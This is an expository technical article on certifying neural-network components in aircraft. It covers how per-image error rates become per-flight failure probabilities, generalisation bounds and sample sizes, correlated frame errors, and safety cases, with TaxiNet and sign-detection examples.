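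A team could argue that the new version is at least as good as the old one. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) studies how to combine claims of improvement with statistical evidence. The formula for a quasi-fault-free system shows roughly how much such a claim helps. Suppose the old version had a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and the team is 90% confident that the new one is no worse. After 10,000 landings without a failure, the new version's expected failure probability is at most about 6 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 10⁻⁴ if the team ignored the old version's record. The team would have to justify the 90% by running both versions on the same recorded landings, which can show that the new network no longer makes the old mistakes but may not reveal new ones.

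## How is a model's error rate turned into a failure probability for the aircraft?

A test of a neural network gives an error rate per image, but a fault tree requires the probability of failure per flight or flight hour. Engineers disagree about whether to convert one into the other.

SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as either correct or incorrect, yet they call their approach performance-based and allow a correct model to have open problem reports, which are records of known defects. EASA's approach is more quantitative. When a safety assessment needs a calculation, EASA expects the performance metrics to give a conservative estimate of the probability of each of the model's failure modes. It admits in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation.

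Some would leave the model's error rate out of the fault tree because a frozen network's errors are design faults, which a spare copy repeats. If a network's error probability is 10⁻³, adding a second copy leaves it at 10⁻³, but an engineer who treats the copies as independent would multiply the two figures and claim 10⁻⁶. The rate also changes with the operational profile, even if the software stays the same. On this view, the team should write a performance requirement, show that the model meets it, and use the fault tree only for hardware.

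Those who want to include a failure probability for the network can reply that the reasons for leaving conventional software out of the fault tree do not apply to a network that misses the runway in 3 of 10,000 images. Its developers know that it errs, can measure how often, and cannot fix the errors one by one. Leaving it out treats its failure probability as zero. The hardware total of 7 × 10⁻⁶ per landing for the overrun warning would be the same even if the system also contained a network that failed on one landing in 1,000.

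Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, gives a definition that accommodates both positions:

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) P(x)

The failure probability per input is the sum of P(x) × 1(x) over all possible inputs x, where P(x) is the probability that x occurs in service, and 1(x) is 1 if the network answers x wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly. For a frozen network, 1(x) never changes, so its errors are systematic, and the only randomness is in which inputs occur, which P(x), the operational profile, describes. If a network misreads every sign in low sun but no others, and 1 in 1,000 of the images it receives shows a sign in low sun, its failure probability is 10⁻³ per image.

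Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, therefore adds the learned component's insufficient performance to the fault tree as a separate event. Fault trees usually include only hardware failures. Parts of the work have already informed the committee writing ED-324.

The argument for including the number is stronger than the objections, but the objections still limit how engineers can use it. They have to state the operational profile it is based on, and they cannot multiply the figures for two networks without evidence that the networks fail independently. EASA asks teams that duplicate a function for reliability to take particular care over independence, for example by checking that the two items' errors are uncorrelated.

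### A braking system that looks for signs

*Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) assesses a system's safety while allowing for the low integrity and variable performance of learned components. The system uses a camera and a neural network to find no-entry signs at an airport, and it warns the crew or brakes automatically when the aircraft gets too close to a restricted area. Pai adapted the example, focusing on the warning, and derived how well the network has to perform.

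The system has to find a sign from 85 metres away. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, the aircraft covers about 46 metres during the three seconds a pilot needs to react, and another 20 metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared. That leaves about 19 metres for detection, which the aircraft covers in 1.2 seconds. The design uses 12 images, so the camera has to supply about ten a second. Conventional software then confirms the sign if the network has found it in at least 6 of the 12 images, consecutive or not.

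Because pilots look out for signs themselves and the system only adds protection, Dmitriev and colleagues classed both the loss of the warning and its malfunction as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. According to Pai, their fault tree allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the learned component misses. They assumed four-hour flights with two no-entry signs each, and halved that allocation to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai calls this a limit per taxi operation, but since the halving accounts for the two signs, it makes more sense as a limit per sign.

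Pai also corrects the 2024 version of the fault tree, which treated a missing alert as equivalent to losing the alert function. An alert can also be missing when every part of the system is switched on and available, because the network has failed to detect the sign. The distinction matters because equipment can usually detect its own loss of power but has no comparable way of detecting a missed sign.

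To get from the limit per sign to a limit per image, let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. The system fails if the network misses it in 7 or more of the 12. If the misses are independent, the probability of this is

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. With p = 0.124, the result is 2 × 10⁻⁴, exactly the limit. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten could therefore serve in a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000.

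The result depends strongly on p. At a miss rate of 0.05 the system would miss one sign in two million, and at 0.2 it would miss one in 260. Dmitriev and colleagues used a Poisson distribution, an approximation normally meant for rare events, and arrived at a permitted miss rate of 0.19 with at least 5 detections needed. Pai considers their justification weak. Under the binomial formula above, those values give a 4 × 10⁻⁴ probability of missing a sign, twice the limit. Meeting the limit with 5 detections would require a miss rate of about 0.17.

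Pai also derives a requirement that the share of misses in a set of 12 images should not exceed 0.187, which allows at most two misses. This cannot sensibly apply to every set, because a network that just meets the required miss rate of 0.1 would have three or more misses in about 11% of sets, and the system would still confirm nearly all of the signs in those sets.

### EASA's nine steps

Pai works down from the safety limit to the network. EASA's nine-step example works mostly upwards, from measured errors to the safety assessment. Here are the steps applied to the sign detector, with invented test results.

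1. **Describe the inputs and outputs.** The network receives a resized camera image and returns a box and a label for each no-entry sign. Conventional software resizes the images beforehand and applies the rule of 6 in 12 afterwards.
2. **List the failure modes.** The network can miss a sign, report one that is not there, or keep repeating an old answer. The remaining steps follow the first of these, the missed sign.
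3. **Choose a metric and a provisional threshold.** The team uses the miss rate on images that contain a sign, with a threshold of 0.1. Overall accuracy would be a poor choice. If only one image in 50 shows a sign, a network that never reports any is right 98% of the time.
4. **Turn the metric into a probability.** On 26,400 independent and representative images of signs, the network misses 8%. The estimated probability of a miss is 0.08 per image.
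5. **Bound the generalisation gap and set a margin.** Hoeffding's inequality, explained below, gives a margin of 0.012. If the margin were too large, the team could constrain the training to get a tighter bound, or change the design of the system.
6. **Repeat the conversion with the margin.** The probability of a miss rises to 0.092 per image.
7. **Analyse the post-processing.** Under the rule of 6 in 12, and with independent misses, 0.092 per image becomes 3 × 10⁻⁵ per sign. This is well below the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴.
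8. **Study the inputs with high error rates.** The team looks for conditions in which the network does much worse than average, and finds ways to reduce the risk there.
9. **Write the safety requirements.** These include the maximum miss rate, the rule of 6 in 12, and any restrictions that came out of the previous step.

Step 8 can overturn the result of step 7. Suppose the network misses the sign in 40% of images in low sun, and 1% of signs appear in low sun. These images add only 0.4 percentage points to the average miss rate, too little to notice in the 8% measured in step 4. But in low sun the system misses 16% of signs even if the misses are independent. Low sun alone then contributes 1.6 × 10⁻³ to the probability that the system misses a sign, eight times the limit. The team would have to exclude low sun from the operational design domain (ODD), improve the network, or add some other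 protection.

EASA does warn that the errors in its method are averages and that applicants should take this into account. Dalla Corte (2026), in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a master's thesis written with the helicopter manufacturer Leonardo, proposes a way to do so. The thesis concerns networks that predict a quantity, such as those in a system that aligns a helicopter with a runway. It defines the exceedance rate, the share of predictions whose error is larger than a safety threshold τ:

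ExR(τ) = (number of samples with error above τ) / (number of samples)

If the threshold marks the point at which an error becomes dangerous, and the data are representative and correctly labelled, this rate is an empirical estimate of the model's failure probability. Dalla Corte sets a maximum of 10% for functions whose failure is classed as minor and 5% for those whose failure is classed as major, and subtracts the margin for generalisation from each. In the parts of the ODD where the model does worst, the limits are 15% and 7.5%. If the model exceeds these limits, the team has to narrow the ODD or return to development.

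Checking the worst regions separately would expose the problem with low sun. But the limits do not come from a failure probability for the aircraft. From minor to major failure conditions, the permitted probability per flight hour falls by a factor of 100, while Dalla Corte's limit only halves. The thesis presents the limits as constraints on the model, to be combined with monitoring, fallback functions and operational limits, so meeting the 5% limit does not establish a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. Someone still has to work out how the rest of the system reduces the effect of the model's errors, as in EASA's step 7.

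### How far can the true error rate exceed the measured one?

The margin in step 5 deals with the difference between the errors a team has measured and those that new inputs will produce. The error rate on the data at hand is the in-sample error, E_in. The expected error rate on new inputs from the same distribution is the out-of-sample error, E_out. A generalisation bound is a statement that, with high probability,

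E_out ≤ E_in + gap

If each wrong answer counts as 1 and each right answer as 0, E_out is the same quantity as Pai's failure probability.

EASA expects the quantitative safety assessment to account for aleatory uncertainty and leaves epistemic uncertainty to the learning assurance objectives. But a finite test always leaves some epistemic uncertainty about the error rate, which the margin accounts for in the safety assessment.

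A team can calculate the gap in two ways, according to EASA: from the complexity of the model, or from its performance on separate data. The complexity approach uses the training data. Training picks, out of a huge number of possible networks, one that fits those data well, so part of the fit may be luck. The more networks there are to choose from, the more luck the team has to allow for. In the simplest version, if training could have produced M different networks and used n independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

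E_out ≤ E_in + √[(ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

A network with a million weights of 8 bits each has M = 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. With a million training images, the gap is about 1.7, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing the gap to the 0.012 used above would take about 19 billion images. More refined methods, such as Rademacher complexity and PAC-Bayes bounds, replace the count of possible networks with a less pessimistic measure, but they still have to account for every network the training might have produced.

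The other approach uses a held-out test set, which the developers have not used to build or choose the network. Only one network takes the test, so M equals 1 and the large term disappears. The result is the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality:

E_out ≤ E_test + √[ln(1/δ) / 2n]

If developers try 20 networks on the test data and keep the best, M is 20 again. At 95% confidence, they then need twice as many images for the same margin.

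Pai applies the two-sided form, with ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), to the sign detector. The measured miss rate may be at most 0.1 and the true rate at most 0.124. Pai takes half the difference, 0.012, as the margin and accepts a probability of 0.001 that the bound fails. This requires 26,393 independent images, which a well-funded team could plausibly collect.

Hoeffding's inequality is much less practical for small error rates. The table compares the number of independent samples each method needs for a margin of 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence.

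| Method | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| Complexity bound for a million 8-bit weights | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Hoeffding's inequality on a held-out test set | 150 million |
| Binomial confidence limit, when the network errs on 3 in 10,000 test samples | 110,000 |
| Test without any errors | 30,000 |

The last figure comes from the formula 3/T used for failure-free tests, with T counting images instead of hours. It is 5,000 times smaller than Hoeffding's because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any error rate, including 50%, where results vary most from one test to the next. They vary much less when errors are rare. If a test has no errors, halving the margin doubles the number of samples needed under the binomial limit, but quadruples it under Hoeffding's inequality. A team that expects few errors should therefore use the binomial limit, which is just as rigorous for counts of right and wrong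 answers. Pai also notes that Hoeffding's sample sizes are pessimistic and that other methods can reduce them.

EASA explains that these bounds hold for almost all data sets, on average over all inputs. The exception is the small probability δ that the test images were unusually easy. Because the bounds limit only the average error, a network can satisfy them and still fail on every sign in low sun.

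EASA and Daedalean began sorting the available methods in their first joint study in 2020, which classified generalisation bounds. Their second study, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), covered topics the first had left out and developed learning assurance further. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of a two-year project by Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis, then added newer methods to the classification.

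The MLEAP Consortium lists misunderstanding generalisation bounds as one of the serious pitfalls in practice. Some complexity measures use norms, which express the overall size of a network's weights, on the theory that a network with smaller weights generalises better. The consortium warns that some of these measures correlate negatively with generalisation. A team that used one to choose between two networks would tend to pick the one that generalises worse.

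In two of its test cases, the MLEAP Consortium aimed for a word error rate of 10% in transcribing air traffic control speech and 95% accuracy in finding damage on aircraft. A margin of one percentage point would be informative for either target, but it would be too wide for an error rate of 10⁻⁴, which is 100 times smaller than the margin.

EASA (2024) used the project's first findings in Issue 02 and expects the final report to support its rulemaking. Under Issue 02, the applicant still chooses the method. For now, a held-out test with a binomial limit is the most practical option for a large network, if the test images are independent and representative.

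### From frames to hours

Because successive frames are not independent, 50 minutes of video at 10 frames a second contain 30,000 frames but far fewer independent samples. The same problem affects the conversion from an error rate per frame to a failure rate per hour. Suppose a network processes 10 frames a second and gets each one wrong with probability 10⁻⁴. The system tolerates brief errors, so a failure means at least five wrong frames in a row. Let r be the probability that an error in one frame is followed by an error in the next. An hour has 36,000 frames, so the expected number of failures per hour is

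36,000 × 10⁻⁴ × (1 − r) × r⁴

Multiplying by 1 − r counts each run of errors only once, however long it lasts. If errors are independent, r is 10⁻⁴.

| Probability that another error follows | Average length of a run of errors | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (independent errors) | 1 frame | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 0.1 | 1.1 frames | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.5 | 2 frames | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 10 frames | 0.24 |
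| 0.99 | 100 frames | 0.03 |

The network has the same error rate per frame in every row. With independent errors, the system appears to fail millions of times less often than the strictest limit in aviation allows. If nine errors in ten are followed by another, the system fails about once every four hours. In the last row it fails less often, but a run of errors lasts ten seconds on average.

To stay below 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, no more than about 4% of errors could be followed by another one. That is implausible for a camera on an aircraft, because an aircraft landing at 70 metres per second moves only 7 metres between frames, and the fog, glare and runway markings hardly change. Tolerating longer runs of errors doesn't help much either. If 90% of errors are followed by another (r = 0.9), each additional frame tolerated reduces the failure rate by only 10%, and the system would have to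 tolerate wrong answers for about ten seconds to reach 10⁻⁵ per hour.

Engineers can estimate r from recorded video by looking at how errors cluster. They also need a set of unrelated photographs, which is ideal for measuring the error rate per image but can't be used to estimate r. They should be careful about extrapolating, because a single value of r will not describe both glare from a cloud, which may pass in a second, and a smear on the lens, which can remain for the whole flight.

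### What this means for the braking system

Pai's calculation for the braking system assumes that misses in the 12 images are independent, which Pai acknowledges they are not. The images all show the same sign and are taken within little more than a second. In the worst case, a network with a miss rate of 0.1 detects nine out of ten signs in all 12 images and misses the tenth in all 12. The system then misses 10% of signs, 500 times the limit, even though the network meets the per-image requirement.

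Pai defends the assumption by arguing that it is used only to set the requirements. Random behaviour lies between the ideal case, a network that is always right, and the worst case, one that is consistently wrong. Anyone who verifies the component has to test it on realistic, correlated images against all the requirements, including the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for missed signs.

This defence works only because of the last condition. The miss rate per image is a useful target during development, since a network that cannot reach it has little chance of passing the test on whole signs. But reaching it does not show that the system meets the limit. To show that, the team has to test the complete component, including the rule of 6 in 12, on whole approaches to signs. At 95% confidence, this takes 15,000 approaches without a missed sign. With two signs per flight, ten aircraft each making four flights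 a day would need about six months.

Counting whole approaches also makes the conversion to hours simple. With a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign and two signs per flight, the total is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, or 10⁻⁴ per hour averaged over a four-hour flight. The FAA's method would not allow the team to average over the whole flight, because the warning matters only while the aircraft is taxiing. The system passes either way, since even 4 × 10⁻⁴ is below the limit of 10⁻³ for a minor failure condition. But the stricter method leaves only 6 × 10⁻⁴ for the hardware and everything else that could prevent the warning.

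False alerts need a separate calculation, which Pai leaves for future work. Pai assumes that nothing at the airport resembles a no-entry sign, and acknowledges that leaving out false detections makes the requirements too optimistic. The rule of 6 in 12 filters out false detections in isolated frames, but not those caused by a fixed object. If the network mistakes a round red advertisement beside a taxiway for a no-entry sign, it will probably do so in frame after frame, every time an aircraft passes. If one flight in 500 passes it, the advertisement alone causes 2 × 10⁻³ false alerts per flight, twice the limit for a minor failure condition under the FAA's method.

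## What does a complete probabilistic safety case for a learned component look like?

A measured failure probability, such as one missed sign in 5,000, supports a safety claim only if the test images resemble those the aircraft will encounter, people labelled them correctly, and the fault tree includes every important failure mode. A safety case states these conditions next to the number so that reviewers can challenge them.

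### From the top claim to the evidence

Consider an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a camera and a neural network to follow the runway centreline. Assume that the authority classes leaving the side of the runway at taxiing speed as a major failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight. The outline of a safety case, with invented allocations, might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Probability per flight |
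|---|---|---|
| The aircraft leaves the side of the runway on at most 1 flight in 100,000 | The claims below | 10⁻⁵ |
| The fault tree includes every significant cause | Hazard analysis and an independent review | None |
| Equipment failures stay within their allocation | Failure rates of similar parts | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The steering program has no dangerous faults | Compliance with DO-178C at level C | None |
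| The network's errors stay within their allocation | 600,000 taxi runs without leaving the runway | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The taxi runs represent the airports, weather and hours of service | Comparison of the test data with flight records | None |

The two allocations add up to 9 × 10⁻⁶, which leaves a small margin. The formula 3/T gives the 600,000 runs. Probabilities apply to events that can happen repeatedly, such as a part breaking or the network steering the aircraft off the runway. The other claims are either true or false, so doubt about them is epistemic uncertainty and does not belong in the fault tree.

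Dong and colleagues give a general template for such a case. Their top claim is that the system is "acceptably safe". Because nobody can test this directly, they replace it with the claim that the system meets a list of safety requirements, and add a side-claim that meeting the list makes the system safe enough. They then use a fault tree to pass the numerical requirements down to the components.

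They identify hazards with a hazard and operability study, in which experts apply guide words such as "too late" or "wrong value" to each flow of data in the system. In their underwater vehicle, a wrong value from the object detector could lead to a collision with a pipeline. They had no official limit on the risk of such a collision, so they suggest using the record of human divers and remote operators as a benchmark, although hardly anyone has collected those data. Aircraft engineers can start from the limits in aviation regulations.

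Many safety cases use goal structuring notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s for drawing safety arguments as diagrams. Rectangles contain goals, which are the claims. Parallelograms contain strategies, which explain how a goal breaks down into smaller ones, for example "argue over each cause in the fault tree". Circles contain solutions, which refer to evidence such as a test report. Rounded shapes contain context and assumptions, and a diamond under a goal means that it has no support yet. The diagram makes gaps in the argument easier to see, but it doesn't show whether the evidence is good.

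### AMLAS

In 2021 Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building the part of the argument that concerns the learned component. It is designed for networks that finish their supervised training before use. In each of its six stages, the team carries out a set of activities, keeps the results as evidence, and fills in a ready-made GSN pattern.

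The team begins with scoping, where it decides which safety requirements from the hazard analysis the learned component has to meet, for example that a wrong position estimate shall not take the aircraft off the runway. In the requirements stage, it turns each of these into a requirement a data scientist can test, such as an error below half a metre on 99.9% of images, in stated kinds of light and weather. This translation needs careful review, because an error of half a metre is safe only if the steering can tolerate it.

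The third stage is data management. The team specifies what makes the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and then collects separate sets for development, for the developers' own tests and for final verification. In the fourth stage, model learning, the team trains the network and records the reasons for its design. In the fifth, model verification, people independent of the developers check the network against its requirements, using data the developers have not seen. In the last stage, deployment, the team installs the network, tests the whole system, and plans what the system will do when the network is wrong or conditions change. If the team finds a problem at any stage, it returns to an earlier one.

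These stages cover many of the same topics as EASA's learning assurance, but they produce an argument, while EASA lists objectives. AMLAS doesn't set an acceptable error rate or explain how to convert an error rate into failures per flight. A team could complete all six stages for the taxiing network and still have to justify the figure of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Engineers have also used AMLAS for a satellite.

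### TaxiNet and the two-metre forecast

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position using a camera on its wing. It outputs the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's heading and the centreline. A conventional controller uses both to steer. Several research teams have analysed the system, making it the field's closest equivalent to a shared test case.

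In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), Asaadi, Denney and Pai set out to calculate how confident one can be that a learning-enabled system is behaving safely at a given moment. Their example system's wing camera, image size and two outputs match TaxiNet's, though they name neither TaxiNet nor Boeing. Their earlier paper, *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2019), defines the main terms. An assurance property is a statement or quantity that bears on whether the system is dependable, and an assurance measure is a probability or probability distribution attached to that property. For the component, the property is the accuracy of the network's distance estimate. For the whole system, it is that the aircraft stays within 2 metres of the centreline, a limit that came from professional pilots.

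Asaadi and colleagues built a dynamic Bayesian network to calculate the system's assurance measure. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows show which variables influence which, together with the conditional probabilities for each variable. A dynamic one repeats the diagram at every time step. The unknown variable is the aircraft's true distance from the centreline, divided into nine bands, seven of which lie within the 2-metre limit. The model starts with the previous position and the neural network's previous outputs, which determine how the controller steered. It then updates the probabilities using the current image, which a set of 280 decision trees sorts into the nine bands. If a detector flags the image as unlike the training data, the model gives it less weight. The assurance measure is the total probability of the seven inner bands.

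The researchers fitted the model to about 37,000 images from a commercial flight simulator, taken in clear and overcast weather at different times of day. In the scenario they present in detail, the model gives a probability of about 95% that the aircraft is within 2 metres. This probability describes what can be inferred about one moment, and the next image may raise or lower it, so it does not mean that the system fails on 5% of taxi runs.

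The model can also forecast up to six steps of 0.33 seconds, or about two seconds ahead. Asaadi and colleagues chose this period because an aircraft that crosses the 2-metre line would take about that long to leave the runway. The forecast becomes less certain with each step because no new images arrive to correct it. They chart this decline but give no rate. In a simplified example, suppose an aircraft inside the limit has a 3% chance of drifting out at each step, and one outside has a 20% chance of returning. If the model starts 95% confident that the aircraft is inside the limit, its confidence falls to 93% after one step and 89% after six.

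The model treats the property as violated when the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30%. The system then uses the measure to decide whether to continue, slow down or stop. Engineers chose the threshold by judgement, as a compromise, because a lower one would stop the aircraft too often. By the usual rule for such decisions, 30% is right if a missed departure from the 2-metre band is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as bad as an unnecessary stop. That threshold may be reasonable for leaving the 2-metre band, but it would be far too lenient for leaving the runway.

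Asaadi and colleagues then compared the model with the neural network's own estimates, under conditions that were not used to develop either. The table restates their results as the share of real departures from the 2-metre band that each detected and the share of safe situations in which each gave a false alarm.

| Neural network trained in | Tested in | Departures detected: neural network / Bayesian model | False alarms: neural network / Bayesian model |
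|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 07:30 | 95% / 100% | 15% / 0% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 | 87% / 100% | 17% / 0% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 07:30 | 85% / 100% | 13% / 0% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 | 1% / 99% | 0% / 20% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 | 20% / 80% | 0% / 2% |

In the fourth row, a neural network trained only in clear weather missed nearly every departure under cloud, and the Bayesian model caught nearly all of them. In the last row, the model still missed one departure in five. The perfect scores would be more informative if we knew how many departures each test contained. Detecting 50 out of 50, for example, would show only that the true detection rate is probably above 94%.

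The assurance measure therefore works better as a warning during taxiing than as evidence for a failure rate before approval. Asaadi and colleagues intend it as part of a dynamic assurance case, in which the numbers change during a mission and people revise the written argument between missions.

### What other teams found

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues at Boeing and two Californian universities looked for conditions in which TaxiNet fails. They used a toolkit called VerifAI to vary the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position in a flight simulator. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Because many runs started up to 8 metres away, the researchers relaxed this requirement so that the aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres in the first 10 seconds and stay there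 for the rest of a 30-second run.

The original network met this requirement in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1%. The network had three main problems: it performed poorly in the early morning, could not handle an intersection with another runway, and behaved erratically on clear afternoons. The researchers suspected that the aircraft's own shadow caused the erratic behaviour, which disappeared when they switched off shadows in the simulator. When they reran the failed cases with the true position in place of the network's estimate, the aircraft met the requirement every time, so the controller had not caused the failures.

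Retraining on images from a wide range of conditions raised the success rate to 82% or 83%, depending on how the researchers sampled the conditions. A training set with extra images of the crossing and the start of the runway raised it to 86%, and only 0.5% of runs left the runway. But this network did worse on the rest of the runway than the other retrained versions. Even if a flight contained only one such run, a 0.5% chance of leaving the runway would be 500 times the limit for a major failure condition. The researchers call a 14% failure rate too high for a safety-critical system, and stress that TaxiNet is a prototype that nobody intended to deploy.

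Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and the network, TaxiNet, with a table of probabilities. To fill the table, they ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images and counted how often it confused one position or heading with another. Of the 7,035 images in which the aircraft pointed straight ahead, the network classified 4,748 (67.5%) correctly and reported a turn to the left in 30.4%. They combined these probabilities with simple models of the controller and the aircraft to form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway (more than 8 metres from the centreline) or turns by more than 35 degrees.

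Their published probabilities are detailed enough to follow one route to failure by hand:

1. The aircraft is on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. Because of the network's errors, the controller steers right with probability 0.266.
2. The aircraft is now to the right of the centreline and pointing right. The controller should steer left, but it goes straight on with probability 0.199.
3. The aircraft is now far to the right. The controller again goes straight on, with probability 0.172, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

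The product gives a chance of about 0.9%, in the model, of leaving the taxiway by this route within three control steps. Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a check that rejects images on which the network seems likely to err. When the probabilities are taken only from the 82% of images that pass, the chance of leaving the taxiway by the same route is about 0.4%.

The calculation assumes that errors at successive steps are independent. A lingering shadow would break that assumption, so the true risk could be quite different. The table of probabilities also depends on the light. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives counts for bright and dark conditions. In the printed excerpt, which covers four of the possible answers, the network was right on 964 of 1,056 bright images of an aircraft on the centreline and pointing straight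 ahead. In the dark it was right on 499 of 1,147, and it more often reported that the aircraft had turned.

*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates a toolbox for statistical testing on TaxiNet. A simulated Cessna started 5 metres from the centreline, pointing 10 degrees off, and taxied for 100 metres while random noise disturbed the camera image. The researchers wanted to show that it would end within 1 metre of the centreline with 90% probability. After 381 runs, the system failed this test. The limit would have to be widened to 1.9 metres according to one of their methods, or 2.25 metres according to a more cautious one. The 1.9-metre limit guarantees a probability of only 80%, because the researchers accepted an error of up to 10 percentage points in the estimated probability.

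### Can anyone compare the figures?

| Study | What counts as a failure | Start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asaadi and colleagues | More than 2 m from the centreline at one moment | During a taxi run | About 5% probability in one scenario |
| Fremont and colleagues | Not within 1.5 m after 10 seconds, or not staying there | Up to 8 m and 30° off | 45% of runs, or 14% after the best retraining |
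| Păsăreanu and colleagues | More than 8 m from the centreline | On the centreline | About 0.9% within three steps, without the image check |
| Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues | More than 1 m from the centreline after 100 m | 5 m and 10° off | More than 10% of runs |

The figures cannot be ranked, so the 0.9% does not show an improvement on the 45%. They are based on different limits, starting positions, periods of time and networks. Asaadi and colleagues describe a network with about 100 layers, while Păsăreanu and colleagues' version has 24.

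The studies do agree that the original system was far too unreliable for an aircraft and that its errors depended heavily on light and weather. They also agree that measuring the network alone was not enough, because a controller can recover from some of the network's errors but can respond to others by steering the aircraft off the runway.

Three of the four teams relied on a flight simulator, so their results also depend on how realistic its images are. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) state that when an image generator stands in for a camera, a safety guarantee holds for the real system only as far as the generator is faithful. Their generator reproduced unseen images of taxiing better than older generators with up to 130 times as many parameters, but the test images were simulated, not photographs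 of a real runway.

### Adding up failure probabilities cell by cell

None of the TaxiNet figures is weighted by how often each condition occurs in service. The reliability assessment model of Dong and colleagues includes that weighting. It divides all possible inputs into small cells and calculates

λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

Here λ is the probability that the network misclassifies the next input, Opᵢ is the share of the operational profile that falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability of an error within that cell. Suppose the inputs to a taxiing network fell into just three cells:

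| Cell | Share of inputs | Error probability in the cell | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view of the centreline | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Shadow across the centreline | 0.09 | 0.002 | 0.00018 |
| Runway crossing | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00050 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.00077 |

The crossing accounts for 1% of the inputs but 65% of the errors, so the team should work on it first. A plain average of the three error probabilities would be 1.7%, more than 20 times too high.

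The model also propagates uncertainty in its inputs to the result. If the crossing's share is 0.01 with a standard error of 0.005, and its error probability is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.01, the upper limit on the total rises to about 0.0013. Most of the increase comes from uncertainty about how often aircraft meet a crossing, which more tests of the network would not reduce.

Real cells are much smaller than these. Dong and colleagues make each cell so small that every input in it should have the same right answer. They estimate the cell's share of the profile by smoothing recorded data into a continuous distribution, and its error probability by running the network on random inputs from the cell. Most cells contain no recorded data and therefore no labelled answer, so for those they treat the network's most common answer as the right one.

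The first tests of the method used artificial data sets in which each input is a point in a square and the network predicts the point's class.

| Data set | Number of cells | Ordinary test error | Estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 62,500 | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 62,500 | 8.0% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.52% |

Dong and colleagues attribute the lower estimates to the networks' robustness to small changes in the input. But the method assumes that the data represent the operational profile. If the test data also represent it, the ordinary test error is already an unbiased estimate of λ, and a tenfold difference in the sparse case is hard to accept. The voting rule probably contributes to the difference, because where a network is consistently wrong throughout an empty cell, the vote takes its wrong answer as the correct label and the cell counts as free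 of errors. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a strong assumption if the network does very badly in some regions, and suggest asking people to label such cells.

Images make the problem much harder. The underwater vehicle's camera produces images of 256 by 256 pixels in three colours, or 196,608 numbers. Splitting the range of each number once would give 2¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ cells, which is a number with more than 59,000 digits. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image to eight numbers, estimate the profile in that smaller space, and test only a random selection of small regions around images they already have. The compression keeps the main objects and blurs the background. This may be acceptable for finding a pipeline, but on a runway the background includes the shadows and worn markings that mislead the network.

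In the underwater case, training the network on deliberately altered images made it more robust and lowered the estimated error probability. The same kind of training cut average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81 for a ground vehicle that reads traffic signs, and Dong and colleagues warn that a loss this large can make the network less reliable overall.

They list several open problems, including how to learn the profile of high-dimensional inputs from sparse data and how to label new test inputs correctly. Because of these limits, the method cannot yet support a figure such as 5 × 10⁻⁶ per flight, but it can help an aircraft team find the conditions that contribute most to the component's failures.

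### Confidence in the argument

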